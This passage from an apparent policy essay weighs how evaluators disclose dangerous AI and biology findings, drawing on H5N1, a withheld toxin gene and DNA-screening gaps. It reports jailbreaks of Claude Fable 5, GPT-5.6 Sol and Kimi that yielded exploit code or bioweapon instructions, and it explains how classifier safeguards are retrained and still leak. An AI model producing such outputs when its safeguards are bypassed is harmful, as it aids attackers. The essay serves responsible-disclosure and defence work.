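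Sharing on this smaller scale worked during the H5N1 affair. Board members received the manuscripts by courier, the group in Geneva read them under tight security, and the foreign experts who read the revised papers in March had to return their copies. The leaks that Ehrlich complains about concerned the board's discussions. Officials gave up only on the much larger task of sharing the papers with every qualified scientist and health official who might ask.

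The legal problem could still recur. A model's answer to a dangerous biology question may contain technical information covered by export controls, and an evaluator may want to send it to a developer in another country. If the evaluator has agreed to keep the material secret, it may be unable to use an exemption for openly shared research. Evaluators should check whether export controls apply before testing starts and, where possible, send the developer only the prompts, since the developer can run them itself.

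Working out what has been withheld is generally easier with an AI evaluation than it would have been with the H5N1 papers. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board saw either paper, and specialists knew the methods. But they would still have needed a suitable laboratory and considerable skill to repeat the experiments. Unless an AI finding depends on a jailbreak, a reader can recover much of the withheld material by typing similar questions into the model. Acting on the answers would still take laboratory work.

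Evaluators have an advantage in timing. In 2006, an NIH panel called for research on how bird flu might start spreading between people, and one of its members recalls that worries about misuse "didn't really surface". The board recommended early review of such projects in 2007, but the government did little until March 2012, when it issued a new policy during the board's meeting. By then the experiments were over and the researchers wanted to publish their papers. Relman said that nobody wanted to discuss these issues "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute".

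An AI evaluator that tests for dangerous biology knows it may find some, so it can decide in advance which details to withhold, who will receive them and how to send them. Someone who finds a jailbreak by accident at home has made no such plans, so a clearinghouse like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would need to have recipients, legal permissions and secure channels ready before the report arrives.

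## How biology has handled dangerous results since H5N1

The H5N1 papers reached the US government's advisers after the experiments were over, when the only question left was publication. Biologists had faced this problem before. In early 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents reported that they had accidentally made mousepox deadly even to vaccinated mice. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, recalls the worry that someone could do the same to smallpox. A year later, another team published its synthesis of poliovirus. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, says the synthesis relied on DNA sequence data and mail-order supplies.

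### From the finished paper to the proposal

In early 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them American, agreed on voluntary guidelines for papers with dangerous results. They could ask for changes or reject a paper if "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits". But an editor sees a paper only after the work is done. By then the researchers may have described the work at a conference, as Fouchier did, and they can send a rejected paper to another journal.

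Later that year a report from the US National Academies proposed reviewing risky projects before they start. It listed seven kinds of experiment to review, including any that would make a pathogen spread more easily or a vaccine stop working. Both H5N1 projects would have qualified for review. The US government adopted such a policy only in March 2012, during the H5N1 dispute.

Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, explains how the 2012 policy worked. Officials checked whether a proposal for federal money involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could reasonably be expected to produce any of seven effects. If so, they checked whether it was "dual-use research of concern", which roughly means research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. If it was, the funding agency weighed the risks and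 benefits and reviewed a plan for reducing the risks. The agency could refuse the money if the plan wasn't good enough. Epstein says the policy would have covered the H5N1 work, but that it held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as much less dangerous work.

In February 2013 the US health department added stricter rules for funding H5N1 experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. A project had to meet seven conditions. For example, the new virus had to be one that could evolve naturally, there had to be no safer way to answer the question, and the department had to expect the scientists to share their results broadly. The last condition is nearly the opposite of redaction, since anybody who thought the results would be too dangerous to publish had to object before the government paid for them.

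In September 2014 the US government required universities and other institutions it funded to review dual-use research. In October, after several accidents at federal laboratories, it paused funding for experiments likely to make flu, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It lifted the pause in 2017, when it set up a new review process for such work. A policy issued in May 2024 covered both dual-use research and work on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Epstein criticises it for dropping the condition that any virus created must be one that could arise in nature. Without that condition, scientists could build a virus whose most likely route to an outbreak is an accident in their own laboratory.

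Review before a project starts can't catch every dangerous result, because scientists don't always know what they will find. The mousepox team was trying to develop a contraceptive for mice when it made a more lethal virus. Fouchier, Kawaoka and other scientists argued in 2014 that unexpected results make it hard to weigh risks and benefits accurately. They were defending their research, but their argument also supports reviewing a project again while it is under way.

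### The rules in late 2026

In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) did not replace the 2024 policy until 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but borderline projects can still get money if an independent review body finds that they fall outside the definition. Scientists must keep checking their work, and if it may now meet the definition, they must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

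The new policy also replaces the list of pathogens with criteria based on outcomes, such as whether the work makes an agent spread more easily. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend the same approach for testing AI models trained on biological data. They want evaluators to assess what a model enables people to do, because a list of pathogens goes out of date and gives a false sense of security.

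The policy is mild on publication. If a journal asks authors to identify research of this kind, the authors must describe the precautions they took. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" reviewing such papers more strictly than usual. Journals can therefore still choose whether to check, 23 years after the editors' statement. The policy is firmer about the stage before submission, since the safety plan for a borderline project can include warning a journal before the authors submit anything.

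It is less clear what scientists can do under the policy today. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which ran out on 17 November, and another gives them 180, until 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the affected projects paused until the agency sets its own requirements. NIH doesn't appear to have done so by early December, so the May 2025 pause still applies to them. The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, objects to the policy itself because it thinks the banned categories are so broad that the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

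Little of this applies to someone who tests an AI model by asking it questions. The policy covers work with biological agents and mostly excludes purely computational research. Institutions without federal funding are encouraged, but not required, to follow similar procedures. Federally funded institutions are directed to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, which could affect a university team that evaluates AI models, but the policy has no guidance on how the team should decide which information does.

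### How often reviewers object

Rappert collected figures on how many papers and grant proposals reviewers had flagged as possible security risks.

| Reviewer | Period | Number submitted | Flagged | Stopped on security grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Society for Microbiology journals | After the 2003 statement | 16,000 papers | 3 | Not given |
| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 papers | 28 | 0 |
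| Wellcome Trust, a research funder | Up to the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 proposals | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 proposals | 0 |

That is about one paper in 5,300 at the microbiology journals and one in 2,600 at Nature's. The Wellcome Trust turned down the last two proposals, but the reason was their scientific quality. The attempt to redact the H5N1 papers was therefore very unusual.

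These numbers show that journals which had promised to look for dangerous papers hardly ever acted on one. That could mean that dangerous papers are rare, or that reviewers are bad at spotting them. Rappert finds the numbers remarkable because US spending on biodefence research had grown by billions of dollars after 2001, and much of that money supported work likely to raise concerns. Several scientific bodies also thought that most scientists had little idea how others might misuse their research. The figures don't include papers that authors toned down before submitting them, and they stop in 2014, so they can't show whether later policies changed anything.

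Journal editors have to find a handful of risky papers among thousands of harmless ones, but a team that tests AI models for biological misuse already knows that its prompts are sensitive. A general screening step would flag nearly all of the team's work and add little information. The team instead needs rules about which details to withhold and when to release them, and two later cases in biology provide better examples of such rules.

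### A toxin gene withheld until there was a treatment

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health published two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* about bacteria from a baby with botulism. The team reported that the bacteria made a new type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H, and that existing antitoxins didn't seem to work well against it. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and doctors rely on antitoxin to treat people exposed to them.

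Scientists normally deposit the sequence of a new gene in a public database when they publish. Arnon's team consulted federal agencies, and the journal let them withhold the toxin gene's sequence until an effective treatment existed. Readers learned that the toxin existed, where it came from and how it behaved in tests, but not the sequence, the one detail that would have helped somebody make it.

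Other laboratories obtained the bacteria and found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, A and F. In 2015 Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that existing type A antitoxin neutralised the toxin completely, so no new treatment was needed. That removed the reason for keeping the sequence secret, and it is now public.

This worked partly because the secrecy depended on a specific condition, so anyone could say what would have to happen before the sequence was published. The H5N1 board had proposed withholding the methods with no such endpoint. An AI evaluator could similarly promise to publish its prompts once the developer's model and its main competitors refuse them, as long as the prompts themselves don't reveal anything dangerous.

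The case also shows that withholding data can delay the correction of a mistake. The team withheld the sequence because it wrongly believed existing treatments would fail. Readers couldn't compare the gene with known ones, so the correction had to wait until other laboratories had the bacteria. An evaluator that withholds a model's answers because it believes they are dangerous should have an outside specialist confirm this early on.

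### A gap in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order screen each order with software that compares it with databases of toxins and dangerous pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that this software could miss toxins that AI tools had redesigned. They worked only in computer simulation and didn't make any of the toxins.

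Horvitz and Wittmann described the problem in an internal report dated 27 October 2023, which is listed on the study's web page, *The Paraphrase Project*. To test their designs, they went directly to the chief executives and chief scientists of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Rich Barton-Cooper, by contrast, says he got an automated reply when he told xAI about a universal jailbreak. Part of the difference is surely that Horvitz, as Microsoft's chief scientist, can reach a chief executive more easily than an outside researcher can.

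The group then had to decide who else to bring in. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* quotes Jacob Beal, a scientist at the screening-software maker RTX BBN Technologies, asking "Who can we safely tell?" The group reasoned that anyone with the tools and skills to repeat the experiment within hours already knew enough to be included. It also asked Microsoft's security staff how software companies handle unknown flaws, and borrowed their procedure.

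Over ten months the group developed a patch, which went out to DNA suppliers worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. A public draft of the study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, followed in December 2024, and *Science* published the final paper on 2 October 2025. The draft appeared about 14 months after the internal report, and the final paper just over 23 months after it. Both waits were longer than the 45 days CERT/CC allows for ordinary software flaws and the 12 months the Frontier Model Forum suggests for biological vulnerabilities in AI models.

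The patch seems to have made a large difference, but the published accounts are hard to compare. Before it, Beal ran 10,000 AI-modified versions of a toxin through the screening, and The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that "almost nothing was caught" but gives no percentage. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026) reports that the patched software flagged 97% of the redesigned sequences. But GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, describes the 97% as a share of the most dangerous sequences only, so the results from before and after the patch may not cover the same set. It also notes that the sequences are computer predictions. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 3% would produce a working toxin.

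The same team later gave four of the patched tools a harder test, described in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two performed well without further changes. A third missed too many dangerous sequences and a fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. Even so, on one of the harder settings the four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Wittmann and colleagues also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and get past the updated screening. They expect this type of screening to become less effective as the design tools improve.

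Readers of that paper can't tell which company's tool did badly, because Wittmann and colleagues, several of whom work for companies that make or use such tools, call the makers Provider 1 to Provider 4. Anonymity may have made it easier for competitors to cooperate. But a DNA supplier choosing a tool would want to know which one did badly, and Wittmann and colleagues say that a tool which does well against ordinary threats may do worse against AI-designed ones. The study is a good precedent for repairing a flaw before publishing it, but it offers little support for naming the flawed product, which is what buyers of AI models need.

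### Somebody to fix it and somebody to keep the data

The DNA study combined coordinated disclosure with redaction. The group warned the companies, waited for a fix and then published, but withheld the data that would help someone repeat the attack. The group had two advantages that the H5N1 board lacked.

One difference was that the companies that made the screening software could fix the flaw, which nobody could have done for H5N1. There were only a handful of these companies, they were easy to identify, and they had good reason to act. Several of them supplied co-authors, and they could send their customers an update.

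The other advantage was that the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, agreed to keep the withheld data and decide who could see it. In 2012, no agency had been willing to do this for the H5N1 papers. Under the arrangement Horvitz described when the *Science* paper came out, IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, and experts review each request. Successful applicants must sign an agreement with confidentiality terms before receiving any material. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. The team used IBBIS again for the data behind its 2026 paper.

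The screening data is mainly useful to people who build or test screening software, so IBBIS probably has far fewer applicants to vet than the H5N1 board's plan would have involved. An evaluator with an AI finding could reasonably copy the arrangement, but should be a little more careful about independence. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS co-wrote both screening papers, so the organisation that decides who can check the results also helped to produce them. An evaluator could instead choose a custodian that had no part in the testing, and the custodian could publish how many requests it receives and refuses.

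Others want managed access for the AI tools themselves. Carter and Butchello's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a system for NTI in which a tool's risk level determines who can use it, as the blog post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) explains. If developers adopt such a system, the people who vet users could probably also vet requests to see withheld findings, so evaluators would not have to build their own process.

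A patch protects people only where suppliers use it, and no US law requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA from suppliers whose screening software has passed tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The agency will also attack the software to look for weaknesses. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them could keep using unpatched software, or none, even though the flaw has been public since December 2024.

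## Whether a weak safeguard can be repaired before publication

The team that found the gap in DNA screening spent ten months getting a patch to suppliers before publishing. An evaluator who agrees to an embargo on a finding about an AI model also assumes that the developer can repair the weakness before the embargo ends. That assumption is riskier for an AI safeguard than for ordinary software. *From bugs to bypasses*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) produced with the National Cyber Security Centre, treats software disclosure as a practice that must be adapted for AI safeguards.

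### How a developer repairs a safeguard

A software flaw is often one specific mistake, such as a missing check on the length of an input. A programmer adds the check, and other programmers can read the new line and see why it works.

A classifier used as a safeguard is usually a smaller AI model, so it has no single faulty line of code to correct. It scores each request by how dangerous it looks and blocks everything above a threshold the developer has chosen. The quickest repair is to lower the threshold, but the classifier then also blocks harmless requests that scored just below the old one.

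The alternative is to retrain the classifier. The developer collects examples of the reported technique and can have another model write many variations on them. The developer also adds harmless requests that look similar, so that the classifier learns to tell the two apart. After training, the developer tests the classifier on examples left out of the training data and counts the dangerous requests that got through and the harmless ones that were blocked.

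Developers can also retrain the main model to refuse, using the same sort of examples. But retraining changes parameters that the model also uses to write code or explain chemistry, so the developer then has to check that nothing else got worse. This is one reason to start with the classifier.

Neither kind of retraining gives the developer a rule it can inspect. The classifier learns a pattern from the examples, and nobody can predict how far that pattern extends. The same request in different words may score just below the threshold, so the repair can stop the reported technique but miss close variants.

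Repairing a safeguard makes it much easier to justify publishing the model's name and the old failure rate, but does less to justify publishing the prompts that got past it. Even after a developer has retrained a classifier, those prompts give attackers a starting point for variations that might work on the repaired model. By contrast, once a vendor has patched a software flaw, a published attack works only on machines that nobody has updated.

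### The repair to Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a prompting method that got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair that followed.

Anthropic released the model on 9 June. It suspended access on 12 June, after the US government learned of the report and imposed export controls. It then trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour, and on 30 June it announced that the government had lifted the controls. The repair therefore took at most 21 days if Amazon found the technique after the release, or 18 days counting from the suspension. Anthropic doesn't say when it first saw the report or when the classifier was ready, so training the classifier may have taken much less time.

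The new classifier blocks the specific technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The price is that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for this, although even a small increase affects a lot of people. If users sent a million harmless coding requests a day and the share wrongly blocked rose from 0.5% to 1%, the classifier would block another 5,000 a day. (Those numbers are invented.)

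Anthropic already sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic believes Amazon's technique unlocked only requests within this margin, not the dangerous ones the classifiers are meant to stop. As evidence, it reports that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

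When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could do the same work in Anthropic's tests. So the repair probably hindered attackers very little. It is still useful evidence that a highly motivated developer can retrain a filter against one narrow technique within three weeks. A universal jailbreak could take much longer to fix, because the developer would have to cover a wide range of harmful requests without blocking similar legitimate ones.

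Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. But the company doesn't say how many attempts the 99% is based on, or how well the new classifier works against variations on Amazon's technique. Results on those variations would be the most useful to an evaluator deciding whether the weakness was fixed.

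The remaining 1% also matters more for some findings than for others. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That may not matter if the few answers that get through are useless, as Anthropic says they are here. It would matter a great deal if they gave accurate instructions on a pathogen, unless the developer noticed the repeated attempts and closed the account.

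### Google's view that repairs take years of work

Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote this, disagree, citing methods that let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

The two sides may be thinking of different repairs. A developer can teach a filter to recognise a known class of attack fairly quickly, as the Fable 5 case suggests. Making a model resist attacks that nobody has tried yet is a research problem, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to solve completely. Clean test results also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but by 3 August Barton-Cooper and Gleave had cited one that made the same model help with cyberattacks.

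Even if Google is right about how long the work takes, outsiders still need a way to report jailbreaks, because a developer with years of work ahead has all the more reason to find out which attacks succeed. Google instead relies on reporting tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. A separate form for legal complaints carries a warning that filling it in "does not guarantee that any action will be taken". Neither tool lets the user describe the method that produced the answer, which a developer needs to know to retrain a filter.

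Google's view also weakens the case for a long embargo. If the real repair is years away, a model will be about as weak after a six-month embargo as it was before, and its users won't have been told about the weakness during that time. An evaluator who agrees with Google should give the developer time for a quick filter change, then publish the model's name and failure rate and keep the method private.

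### What developers do with a report

Some developers respond well to reports of weaknesses, at least when the reports come from governments. Xander Davies leads the UK AISI team that simulates attacks on AI systems. His team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team shares such results with the companies, and Davies says, "They try to fix it, report something back to us." These fixes may not work, but a tester who hears back can run the attack again to check.

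Barton-Cooper was less successful with xAI, now called SpaceXAI. The company's reward programme for security flaws excludes problems with the model's behaviour but gives an email address for reporting them, which he used. More than nine months later, he had received only an automated reply. The company may have repaired the weakness without telling him, but someone who reports a weakness can't sensibly set an embargo, or agree to extend one, without knowing whether anybody is working on a repair.

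Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a developer may stay silent for legal reasons. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting risks, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." They don't show that this was xAI's reason, and having too few people to answer reports would explain the silence just as well. If liability is the reason, a politer or better-written report won't help, and the reporter needs a deadline or an outside coordinator.

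Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, falls between these cases. In July 2026 Peter Garraghan of the AI security company Mindgard found that Kimi could be manipulated into giving instructions for biological weapons and assassinations. The BBC made this public on 29 September. Fox News' *Moonshot AI probes Kimi model after bioweapon instruction findings* (2026) reports that Moonshot opened an internal investigation.

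The BBC published its report 60 to 90 days after the discovery, depending on when in July the weakness was found. If Mindgard told Moonshot straight away, the company had at least two months to act, which is more than the 45 days CERT/CC allows for a software flaw. If Moonshot first heard about the problem from journalists in September, it had almost no time. The delay would reflect poorly on Moonshot in the first case and on Mindgard in the second, so a fair judgment depends on when Mindgard gave notice and when Moonshot replied. Evaluators should publish both dates with every finding, since they take only one line and don't help attackers.

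Pressure from outside seems to change how developers behave. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic set up a programme for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it after coordinating the timing with the company. Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical weapons is much stricter, barring participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. There are good reasons to keep the prompts secret after a repair, because related techniques may still work, but these don't apply to the fact that someone found a weakness or to how many days the company took to fix it.

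### When people have already downloaded the model

An embargo on a finding about an open-weight model is most useful before the developer releases the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot released on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. During those 11 days, Moonshot could still have changed the model or postponed releasing the weights. An evaluator who finds a serious weakness before the weights are out has a strong reason to tell the developer privately and delay publication, because this is the last chance to repair every copy.

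Once a model's weights are released, the developer cannot repair the copies that people have downloaded. But many people use open-weight models through companies that run them on their own servers, and an embargo on the findings can give those companies time to put a classifier in front of the model or replace it with a safer version.

A filter run by a model's host helps more when the model is too large to run at home. Moonshot describes its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as belonging to the 3-trillion-parameter class. At one byte per parameter, a copy takes up about three terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. An attacker without expensive hardware would probably have to use a host, where a filter would be a real obstacle. The filter would not affect an attacker who runs a small model on a laptop.

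The other possible benefit is a safer next version. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks before introducing it on 24 October. If a developer does this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, the change should hold up better than trained refusals once users can download and modify the model, because removing the refusals doesn't teach the model the missing material.

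But Moonshot's change concerned cyberattacks, while Garraghan's finding was about biological weapons and assassinations. Anyone who preferred an older Kimi model could keep the copy they had.

The prospect of a better next version is therefore a weak reason for a long embargo. The developer can work on that version just as well after the public knows the current model's name and failure rate, and will probably be more motivated to. If an evaluator waited the 12 months that the Frontier Model Forum suggests for specific biological vulnerabilities, a year of new users would download Model B without knowing about its weakness. A few weeks would be enough to warn the main hosts. No delay would make the exact prompts safe to release, however, because they will work on old copies for as long as anyone keeps them.

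### When several developers have the same weakness

If one developer announces that it has fixed a jailbreak while other developers' models are still vulnerable, the announcement can make things worse for them. As in software, a common deadline works better than waiting for every developer to finish, because waiting gets harder with each company involved. Suppose five developers have the weakness and each has an 80% chance of repairing it within 45 days. If their chances are independent, the chance that all five finish in time is only about a third. If one of the models is open-weight and already public, they will never all be ready.

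Developers can't share repairs as easily as software vendors can. Two companies that use the same faulty software component can often install the same patch, but each AI developer trains its classifier for its own model and its own rules about what to block. Developers can share examples for retraining, though. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement that lets members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, exchange this sort of information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to say publicly how much they use the agreement.

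The person who found the jailbreak may not be free to warn other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes leave it unclear whether a participant may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. An evaluator who expects a weakness to affect several developers' models should settle this before signing an agreement or submitting anything.

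### Checking that a repair holds

Developers change safeguards without telling anybody, and BioTIER's repeated tests found both increases and decreases in refusal rates within weeks. An evaluator's result can therefore be out of date by the time an embargo ends. The developer may have quietly fixed the weakness, or fixed it and then accidentally undone the repair in a later update.

A developer may loosen a repair for good reasons. Anthropic says it will keep refining Fable 5's classifier so that it blocks fewer legitimate requests. Programmers will welcome that, but each change could make the old technique partly effective again. The evaluator should repeat the test just before publication and, if possible, a few months later, and give the date of each result.

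A small improvement is hard to distinguish from luck. In the example, Model A answered 60 of 200 dangerous questions before the repair. If it answers 50 of 200 new ones afterward, the difference could easily be chance, but if it answers only 10, the repair has clearly had an effect.

If a repaired model refuses all 100 questions that the evaluator had held back, its true failure rate on similar questions could still be as high as about 3%. An evaluator would need around 300 refusals in a row to support a claim that the model refuses 99% of such questions. Neither result would show how the model handles a new kind of attack, so the evaluator can accurately say only that the model passed a particular test on a particular date.

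### Missing figures on repair times

As Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain, the confidentiality agreements also keep policymakers and the public from seeing how quickly developers respond to findings. The proposed embargoes for AI findings therefore rest mostly on experience with software and on guesswork.

Fable 5 is a poor basis for estimating repair times in general. Anthropic had taken its newest product off the market and presumably did all it could to bring it back quickly. A developer that receives an email from a stranger about a model still on sale has much less reason to hurry. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. But an evaluator setting an embargo needs to know when the work is likely to finish, which the promise doesn't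 cover.

Useful records would give the dates when the developer received each report, when it first took a partial measure, and when an outsider confirmed the repair. They would also show whether the developer changed a filter or retrained the model, how well the repaired safeguard worked against variations on the technique, and how many more harmless requests it blocked than before.

A developer's repair records would have to include the weaknesses it has not repaired. Suppose a developer receives reports of ten weaknesses, repairs six in 20 days each, and has done nothing about the other four after 100 days. It could truthfully say that its average repair takes 20 days. But the average wait across all ten, counting the unrepaired four at 100 days each, is already 52 days and rising.

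## How much a published weakness helps an attacker

If a weakness is kept secret during a slow repair, attackers who have already found it can keep using it. Publishing it may speed up the repair, but also reveals it to other attackers. The evaluator therefore needs some idea of how many attackers would know about the weakness anyway and how many would learn of it only from the report.

### When secrecy works

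Soldiers hide their defences, while many programmers say there is no security through obscurity. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, law professor Peter Swire (2001) tries to explain why both could be right. He imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser falls in, but the next has heard about the pit and walks around it, so the trick works only once unless the owner keeps digging new pits.

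Secrecy protects software less well than it protects a military base, because attackers can easily test a firewall or a popular program again and again and tell each other what they learn. Secrecy works better for a hidden camera, because a trespasser can walk past it many times without finding out where it is.

Secrecy protects some of an AI model's defences better than others. Anyone can ask a chatbot a dangerous question, reword it and try again, so a developer can't expect to hide for long that its model answers such questions when asked plainly. Account monitoring is harder to test, because an attacker can be banned for trying. An evaluator who discovers which behaviour gets an account banned should leave that out of the report, even when publishing nearly everything else.

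Swire developed the argument in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. He considers separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

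In an AI finding, the model's name and failure rate fall mostly in the open-source category, the exact prompts fall under information sharing, and harmful outputs are close to the military category.

Swire thinks disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, no private channel reaches only friendly parties, and nobody can order the defenders to act. Those conditions describe an AI company's customers well, but not the developers, whom an evaluator can usually reach by email.

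Swire also presented the article on the Full Disclosure mailing list, in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected that Swire had missed ways in which computers differ from physical objects. People notice a stolen chair, but they may not notice that they have been hacked. AI evaluators may likewise not notice when someone misuses a closed chatbot. In a comment on Shostack's security blog, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attack.

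### Why AI may differ from software

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that holding it back was futile. One of them also drew on software security, pointing out that researchers in that field often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw.

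Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against borrowing these conclusions. They ask whether attackers could use the knowledge and whether attackers would have obtained it anyway. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what the researcher releases. For an AI finding, a description of the general method helps people who can write their own jailbreaks, while the exact prompts also help people who can only copy and paste.

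To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a good fix exists, how many people will work on it and how easily it spreads. Software does well on all three. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. AI misuse, by contrast, often exploits human habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can remove people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

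They were writing mainly about research and released models, so their conclusion doesn't apply directly to findings about safeguards. A developer can update a closed model's filter as easily as a website, but no update can protect the public from a pathogen that the model has already helped someone make.

Findings about open-weight models are closer to a 2003 case in which a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no simple and fully effective remedy except replacing the whole system, and locksmiths accused the researcher of being irresponsible.

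Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasons this way, no one's restraint makes a difference. They think researchers should ask what decision they want the whole field to make.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

The best-known measurements of how disclosure affects attacks come from a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş of zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before the public knows about it. They started with publicly known flaws and used records from the antivirus company Symantec to identify malicious files that exploited them. They then searched the download histories of 11 million Windows computers to see when those files first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw became public, they counted a zero-day attack (Bilge and Dumitraş, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, 2013).

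They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. Attackers had secretly used them for between 19 days and 30 months, or 312 days on average. Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* gives a median of eight months and treats all these durations as lower bounds. Most of the secret attacks were small, with 15 of the 18 flaws affecting fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

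After disclosure, Symantec recorded between 183 and 85,000 more variants of the malicious files per day. According to Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation*, attacks at least doubled in every case, usually increased by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and sometimes by a factor of 100,000.

These results support part of each side's argument. Attackers knew about some flaws long before the public did, as advocates of full publication say, but they used them sparingly, and publicity brought in far more attackers.

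The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Variants are counted by file rather than by victim, and attackers can repackage one program many times, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains the whole rise. Disclosure also helps an antivirus company spot attacks on a flaw, so part of the rise may come from better detection. Attackers were already using all 18 flaws before disclosure, so the results provide little evidence about flaws that nobody was using.

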